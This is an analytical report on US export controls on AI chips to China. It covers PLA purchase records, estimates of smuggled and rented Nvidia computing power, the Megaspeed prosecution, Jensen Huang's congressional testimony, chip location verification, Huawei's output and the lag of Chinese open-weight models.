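Nvidia thinks critics greatly overstate the importance of these records. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to think the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Another spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that recycling small quantities of old products "doesn't enable anything new", and that military use of restricted chips would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance.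 Jensen Huang had argued more broadly that China does not need American technology to build its military. In the first week of December 2026, shortly after his reinstatement as chief executive, congressional committees questioned him about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Javaid and Bond report in *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security* (2026) that he denied endangering the country.

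Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is mostly right about the visible quantities. If each of the roughly 260 PLA requests for A100s or A800s was for eight chips, and every chip arrived, the PLA would have gained about 2,100 chips with a combined TPP of about 10.4 million. Under BIS's November rule, even that would not be a "significant" amount if a single data centre rented it to Chinese companies. The chips would still be useful to an army, since the 80-gigabyte version could run about a thousand copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. But they would not be nearly enough to train a leading model.

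Nobody outside China knows what share of the PLA's purchases is public. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, and they think the PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies that have never worked with it. A unit buying chips for a nuclear weapons programme would be unlikely to publish its request. Rizzo acknowledges that Nvidia cannot track individual resales, so the company can't supply the missing number either. "A few dozen" is therefore a guess about the total, and it seems too low, because a single university's contracts in 2026 involved 58 chips.

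The claim that the chips are old and second-hand fits many of the A100s but is harder to apply to the H200, a much newer chip. The claim that restricted chips are useless without Nvidia's support looks wrong. The Rocket Force's engineers reported training a model on A100s nearly three years after the ban, and Chinese firms evidently keep enough servers running to rent them out for months at a time.

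"Millions to spare" is also hard to reconcile with what is known about China's output. Bresnick's figure for Huawei's newest AI chips is only 750,000 in 2026, although older and weaker chips would add to that. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, also suggests that Chinese supply is much tighter. In passages that Stan quotes, the commission says China is trying to evade the controls to get chips for its military AI. It calls China's gap in computing power "substantial" and attributes it largely to the controls.

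But the commission's finding is about China as a whole, and the military may get priority when chips are short. The purchase records don't show whether it does, because a laboratory may request an H100 without needing one. Nvidia's chips are faster and most AI software runs on them easily, so a PLA laboratory would have reason to request them even if it had plenty of Ascend chips. A researcher measuring dependence would need to know what the laboratory did when it couldn't get Nvidia's chips, and the PLA does not publish that.

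Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA, who runs a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". He had good reason to play down the damage, so his admission is some evidence that the restrictions had an effect.

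## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach China?

The Nvidia chips in Chinese military purchase records are a small part of the restricted computing power that Chinese buyers have obtained. They have done so in three main ways: buying chips resold through a third country, buying through subsidiaries outside China, and renting chips in foreign data centres. American law has treated these three methods very differently.

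Reselling a restricted chip to China without a licence has been illegal since October 2022, whichever country it passes through, but only under American law. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that selling these chips is not a crime inside China, where dealers advertise them online.

Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could legally buy restricted chips in most countries until November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence. A gap remains inside the United States, because a sale from one American address to another is not an export. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. On 12 November 2026, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to address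 the position of Chinese companies' American subsidiaries.

Renting chips was generally legal until the November 2026 rule if the owner was not Chinese and the customer was not under sanctions or doing prohibited military work. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Chinese firms such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

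According to Epoch AI, researchers at CNAS thought in late 2023 that chip smuggling into China was still fairly low but would grow. In a 2025 working paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into the country in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. When Bloomberg reported Chinese plans for data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, some people close to the American investigations doubted that any organised network could supply that many, according to Tom's Hardware.

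Combining two methods, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 660,000 "H100 equivalents" had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 equivalent is any quantity of chips with the peak 8-bit speed of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.3.

One method of estimating smuggling starts with the suppliers. Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted these because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. The resulting estimate was 530,000.

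For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two results are reassuringly close, but the evidence behind them is weaker than it looks. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of public allegations, and prosecutors have yet to prove either at trial. Epoch AI and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, who arrived at 452,000, both took much of their dealer models from Grunewald and Fist, so the three estimates do little to confirm one another.

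SemiAnalysis has a larger figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20. The figure comes from the firm's own model of where every AI chip is made and sent, and the firm gives it as a minimum, without a range.

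If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B200s at 2 kilowatts each, it would run 750,000, with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Both H100 figures are well above Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis included most of 2026.

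Nanos and colleagues support their firm's figure with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server sent through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The customs code also covers ordinary servers. The prices are harder to explain innocently, because servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

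Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which need less than half a gigawatt. So most of the 1.5-gigawatt figure is based on trade in earlier years or on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025.

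### Smuggling, renting and lawful supply

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025, lawful imports and Chinese factories had supplied China with AI computing power equal to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. On its median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power inside China.

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Chinese production, to end of 2025 | About 1.2 million |
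| Nvidia H20s alone (included above) | About 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| H200s imported under licence, December 2025 to early November 2026 | About 40,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | Perhaps 500,000 to 900,000 |

Grunewald (2026) estimates the H200 figure in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The estimate may be low, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the third quarter would amount to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

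The rental figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the computing power available to China, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Subtracting the chips inside China leaves about 900,000 for rental. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total, which would leave only about 500,000 for rental. These sources used different methods, so the true number could easily lie outside that range.

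Huawei is expected to make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Even if each were as fast as an H100, a generous assumption, their combined computing power would be only about one and a half times what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, may have used more than one of these routes. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The renting was generally legal, but Megaspeed needed a licence to buy the chips if its ultimate parent was in China. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have Chinese ties. Sending the chips into China would have been smuggling, which Megaspeed denies.

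*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes a short account of the case from the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an inspection in Singapore with local officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked for records on whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

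Nobody has publicly settled where all the chips are. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. They allege that he used his companies as a front to order Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, and that he coordinated the shipments (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They accuse him of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, both of whom they had charged in March. Liaw is awaiting trial and the other two men are fugitives.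 This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). In these charges, prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

Given the new indictment, Epoch AI's estimates may also count some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but they overlap if Shao bought some of the Super Micro servers for Megaspeed.

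### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips leak out along the way (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and Nvidia had argued that the size and complexity of data centres made smuggling "extremely difficult" (TweakTown, *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*).

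Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Senator Andy Kim pressed Jensen Huang about companies that rent out computing power. Huang said their users were "not my customers" and identifying them was "a real problem".

In his carefully worded prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. The legal test is stricter, because awareness of a high probability of diversion also counts as knowledge. Still, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee expects to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 17 December.

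### Catching smugglers

Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction.

But smuggling can still be profitable. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and sells them for $150 million, a mark-up at the low end of those Epoch AI reports. The profit is $50 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in four and the civil penalty is $200 million, the expected penalty is also $50 million, so the smuggler breaks even. If the servers sell for twice what they cost, smuggling is profitable. The threat of prison should deter people in the United States, but someone who stays in China may never be imprisoned or fined.

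The smuggling cases have grown. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global concerned 1,776 H100s. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based smuggling operation. The Wire China (2026) notes that the announcement got little attention because Trump announced the H200 sales on the same day.

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company and that $510 million worth of them reached China in April and May 2025. A Bangkok firm reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that running them would have taken over 100 megawatts, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. A supplier could have noticed this mismatch before shipping the servers.

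BIS has few people to look for such things. It employs several hundred staff to control dual-use exports to the whole world, and in 2024 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. A blog by the software company SoftwareSeni, a weak source, puts its enforcement budget at $122 million a year, a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

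Enforcement has still had some effect. According to a 2025 news report excerpted by OODA Loop, smuggling had become harder, partly because of American pressure, and some Chinese engineers had begun flying abroad with suitcases of hard drives so they could use American chips there.

### Checking where a chip is

Since BIS can't visit every data centre, some members of Congress want exporters to verify remotely where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had moved. The act is not yet law, but the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes it, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026).

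The simplest check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Malaysia replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres from Singapore and can't be in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in under 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network can also delay the reply from a chip that is in Malaysia.

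Regular checks of this kind might have prevented much of the argument over Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips, though not all of it, because a chip boxed in a warehouse can't respond to a check. The checks also wouldn't stop users in China from renting computing power, because rented chips are where their owners say they are. For chips already in China, the checks would come too late.

Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help identify and locate chips. Huang warned the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept it. Foreign buyers could reasonably worry that a chip built to reveal its location to an American company might also reveal other information. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking.

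Owners could also tamper with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends hardware that reveals tampering, on the grounds that nobody can make chips completely tamper-proof. That could work fairly well against a dealer who needs to keep buying from the same supplier, but it would work less well against a state laboratory, which could keep its chips offline and ignore the supplier's questions.

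### What leakage costs

Smuggled chips are expensive. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, but on the black market they would cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion. The chips have also been hard to buy in bulk. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so a company would have needed about 400 orders to fill a large training cluster of 100,000 chips. The Super Micro allegations suggest that large buyers have since found suppliers who can fill large orders, so buying in bulk has probably become easier.

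Chinese companies can avoid the black market by renting computing power abroad, but they can lose access at short notice, so they can't be sure that chips will be available for a model they plan to train next year. Nanos and colleagues describe reports that, after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers the customers had already ordered, and banks paused loans for related projects. On 20 November Trump said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", then added that he had not briefed his officials.

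Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up from about a fifth to more than half of the AI computing power inside China. This uncertainty makes it hard for American officials to set a sensible limit on lawful sales.

The extra cost matters much more to companies than to the military. At double the price, sixteen H100s cost a PLA laboratory about half a million dollars more, which is trivial for an army, while 100,000 cost a company $3 billion more. Smuggling therefore largely defeats the aim of keeping small numbers of chips from the PLA, but only partly defeats the aim of slowing the companies whose models the PLA uses.

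## Have the controls slowed China's chipmaking and AI?

Smugglers get chips past the controls, but China could get many this way and still not have enough. How far behind it is depends on the measure. Its AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, it has perhaps a seventh to a ninth of America's computing power, and its best published models trail the best American ones by a few months.

### The chips China makes

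Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about a seventh of the speed of the B300. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. With a quarter as many chips, each a seventh as fast, Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power. (Bresnick's figure of less than 1% seems to be lower because it counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors.)

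The Ascend 950 is also weaker on paper than its predecessor, the 910C, which had about three-quarters of an H100's speed. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noticed the decline in Huawei's published plans. The decline may partly reflect a redesign for the less precise arithmetic that AI developers increasingly use.

SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the equipment controls have, for now, kept China from getting beyond the 7-nanometre level. SMIC doesn't publish its yields (the share of working chips on each wafer), so outsiders have to guess how much of its capacity it wastes.

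Yields may matter less than they seem, because Huawei is likely to run out of memory first. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with less than a tenth of its advanced capacity. But it expected CXMT, China's leading maker of this memory, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips.

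If Huawei really makes 1.5 million chips this year, either Chinese memory production has far exceeded that forecast or Huawei is still using a lot of foreign memory. In July 2025, the historian Chris Miller thought most of Huawei's memory was foreign, either bought or smuggled (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). Epoch AI still considered memory the main bottleneck in September 2026.

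Huawei's sales also overstate what Chinese factories can do. In October 2024 it emerged that TSMC had been making dies for Huawei in breach of American rules. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the number at hundreds of thousands at least, and Miller's AI Frontiers article puts it at more than 2 million. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 older 910Bs, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026). A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so those chips took about 2.4 million dies. If Miller is right, most of them could have come from TSMC.

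Huawei hopes to make up for its weaker silicon with larger chips and with "SuperPoDs" that each connect 8,192 of them, whereas Nvidia links 72 of its own at full speed in a single rack. Huawei also plans to start stacking arithmetic dies on top of one another in 2030. Nvidia reportedly intends to do the same in 2028 with denser dies, so Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until at least 2030.

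### The computing power China has

China has more computing power than it makes because it also buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026) gives a ratio of nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

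Counting only the chips located in China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts these at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents in the country at the end of 2025, so rented chips could raise its total by about half and cut the American advantage from sevenfold to about fivefold. The ServerNews report also forecast 2.8 million rented H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, but it appeared before BIS's November rule on renting.

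The gap is wider at individual sites, which matters because companies prefer to train a large model on chips in one place. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. From the count they estimated how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they could run, which was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity.

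China may also be wasting some of the chips it has. Miller cites 2025 media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, partly because state-owned companies had built data centres and run them badly. If that was even half true, part of China's chip shortage came from poor management and had little to do with US policy.

### How far behind the models are

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so most recent estimates of their lag compare open models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of ability as Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)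 compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from those whose questions are secret. Estimates for cybersecurity come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

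| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
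| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

Open models trail by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, which suggests that the shorter lags understate how far behind they are. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar ones, and this makes a model look better than it is. Raschka also points out that American companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released. Wang estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, which is plausible if both points are given some weight.

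The cybersecurity lag is the most relevant to the military. Barry's figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On three simulated networks, AISI found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, although neither completed AISI's hardest test. Even with a lag of about five months, anyone can still get a capable tool. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

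None of these figures isolates the effect of chips. By Raschka's method, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford. An open model's lag therefore depends a good deal on its developers' skill and on what they choose to publish, as well as on their hardware.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

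New AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At that rate, a country with a seventh to a ninth of America's computing power is a little over two years behind in capacity, but Chinese AI models are months behind American ones.

One reason is that only part of a country's computing power goes into its best model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four American companies share 900 units of computing power equally. Each uses a tenth of its share to train its next model, and most of the rest to serve customers and run experiments, so each model gets 22.5 units. If two Chinese companies share 100 units equally and each uses 30% for training, their models get 15 units each. The American companies have nine times as much computing power in total, but each of their models gets only one and a half times as much as each Chinese model.

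Matching an existing model is also easier than building the first one. By the time a Chinese company tries to match an American model, its engineers know that the result is possible and often roughly how to get it. They may also be able to train on the American model's answers. The cost of any fixed level of ability also falls quickly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* cites a finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost halved every three months or less, and at that pace a ninefold cost disadvantage disappears in about nine months. This is probably an extreme case, since it covers running a model rather than training one, and GPT-3.5 was soon easy to beat.

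The computing gap affects how much a country can do with its best model more than how good that model is. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to use it. Parrack argues that a computing advantage will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. It can also run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which would eventually widen the gap in model quality too.

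### China without the controls

China's lag is easier to measure than to explain, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls. A lag of four months could mean that the controls did nothing, or that Chinese companies would otherwise have caught up.

In his AI Frontiers article, Miller makes the boldest claim about how China's chipmaking would have developed without American pressure. He thinks SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With government support, it would then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC and ahead of Samsung and Intel. He also thinks CXMT would have been able to make better memory.

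SMIC would probably have done better with EUV machines, but saying it would have reached second place is a guess. Samsung and Intel had EUV machines and still fell behind TSMC. SMIC's position would also have depended on which controls were absent. With no controls at all, Huawei would presumably have kept ordering its processors from TSMC, and Chinese AI companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, so SMIC would have had fewer customers for advanced chips.

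Some evidence that the controls slowed China's chipmaking is also weak. CSIS notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls came in, but BIS issued them in October, when China had already made most of that year's chips.

The comparison is harder still for models, because several other things were changing at once:

- **Stockpiles and early gaps in the rules.** There was significant stockpiling in China, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rules allowed. RAND reports that the Commerce Department had realised its mistake within a month of issuing those rules but took almost a year to correct it.
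- **Leakage.** Smuggled and rented chips reduce the shortage that the controls were supposed to create.
- **Lawful sales.** Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, think that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage in the short term.
- **Distillation from American models.** This shortens the lag without any change in China's supply of chips.
- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers' thriftier methods also shorten the lag, and the controls may have prompted some of them.

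How much these points excuse the controls depends on whether the question is what a real chip shortage would do or how well the actual US policy worked. If DeepSeek trained a good model on chips it could lawfully buy, its success is weak evidence about the effects of a real shortage. But leakage and loopholes were part of the actual policy, so they count against it.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards compressing models and running them more cheaply. It also counted how often developers copied the code of open language-model projects to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked project and by 0.012 per American-linked one. The Chinese increase was much larger, but it amounted to only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Chinese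 companies were also releasing popular models during these years, which could have drawn in developers regardless of American policy.

Measurements disagree about whether the lag has grown as the rules tightened. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A larger gap since then would fit with the controls beginning to hurt as older chips aged. By Raschka's method, though, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, which suggests that Chinese developers have been catching up.

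The testimony of Chinese engineers may be better evidence than the trend. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate to a Chinese audience. The controls very probably slowed DeepSeek, though nobody can say by how many months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens the chip controls and its measures against distillation.

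### What happened to individual firms

Economists can make a better comparison by studying companies, because a rule usually affects some firms but not similar ones. The most careful such study examines an older American control. In 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many exporters stopped selling these goods to China altogether to avoid the risk.

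The draft rule covered 77 categories of product, and BIS dropped 18 of them before issuing the final version. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used those 18 as a control group. They compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the spared ones:

effect = change at firms that had imported restricted goods − change at firms that had imported only spared goods

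This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as China's rapid growth.

| Outcome after 2007 | Effect, relative to earlier levels |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods | +361% |

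The United States imposed the rule alone, and other countries did not fully replace the lost imports. The affected firms did more research in response, as did the Chinese companies that already supplied them with similar goods. Most of the response came from firms not owned by the state, so it was probably not just state companies filing patents on officials' orders.

The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which products to spare partly by how useful they were to the military and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The two groups of firms may therefore have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Patents also measure effort better than success. A firm that files 40% more of them has not necessarily replaced the American product, and may well be worse off than if it could still buy it. The restricted goods were mostly electrical and other machinery and their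 parts, so the results are weak evidence that Chinese firms can develop an EUV machine.

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare companies before and after BIS added them to the Entity List with similar companies it had not listed. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%, and most of the effects lasted. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the typical listed company shrank but did not fail.

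These effects are very large and may be overstated. The researchers, who work for MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the US government, could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new company that BIS had not yet found. If it had, the listed company's revenue would fall in the data even though the group as a whole carried on. BIS also picks its targets deliberately, so a listed company may have been facing other troubles at the same time.

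Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed firms filed more patents or did more research. This is consistent with falling sales, since a company can lose half its sales and still work harder to replace its suppliers. But some of the reported gains are in research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue. If revenue falls from 100 to 42 and research spending stays at 10, intensity rises from 10% to 24%.

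### Do the controls help China replace American technology?

The most serious argument against the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers in ways Beijing could not by itself. In reply, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, points out that China's chip drive began in 2014, well before the controls. CSIS estimates that public funding for the drive has reached about $150 billion, nearly three times what the United States authorised in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

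The reply is correct about the policy but doesn't address part of the argument. China's government had plenty of money and ambition before the controls, but Chinese toolmakers lacked customers because Chinese factories preferred foreign machines, which worked better. Despite years of subsidies, Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. CSIS puts their share at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. In etching and deposition it has reached 40%. A factory manager who fears losing an American supplier has a reason to try a Chinese one, and subsidies could not provide that reason.

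The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it, because Chinese machines were also improving. CSIS thinks the gains come mostly from equipment for older types of chip. China also missed its broader target of making 70% of the chips it used by 2025, reaching only about 30%. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has told Xi Jinping that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That deadline looks hard to meet for advanced chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV machine, partly from old ASML components, but Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines for its factories until after 2030.

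Market shares can also mislead, because cutting imports raises the domestic share even if domestic production doesn't grow. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Suppose that China used to buy 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and the controls cut the foreign chips to 20. The domestic share would rise from 20% to 50%, but China would have 60 fewer chips in total. But Huawei's output has grown a lot, from a reported 200,000 chips in 2024, as Epoch AI notes, to an expected 1.5 million this year. So the domestic share is rising partly because Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones and partly because China can get fewer foreign chips.

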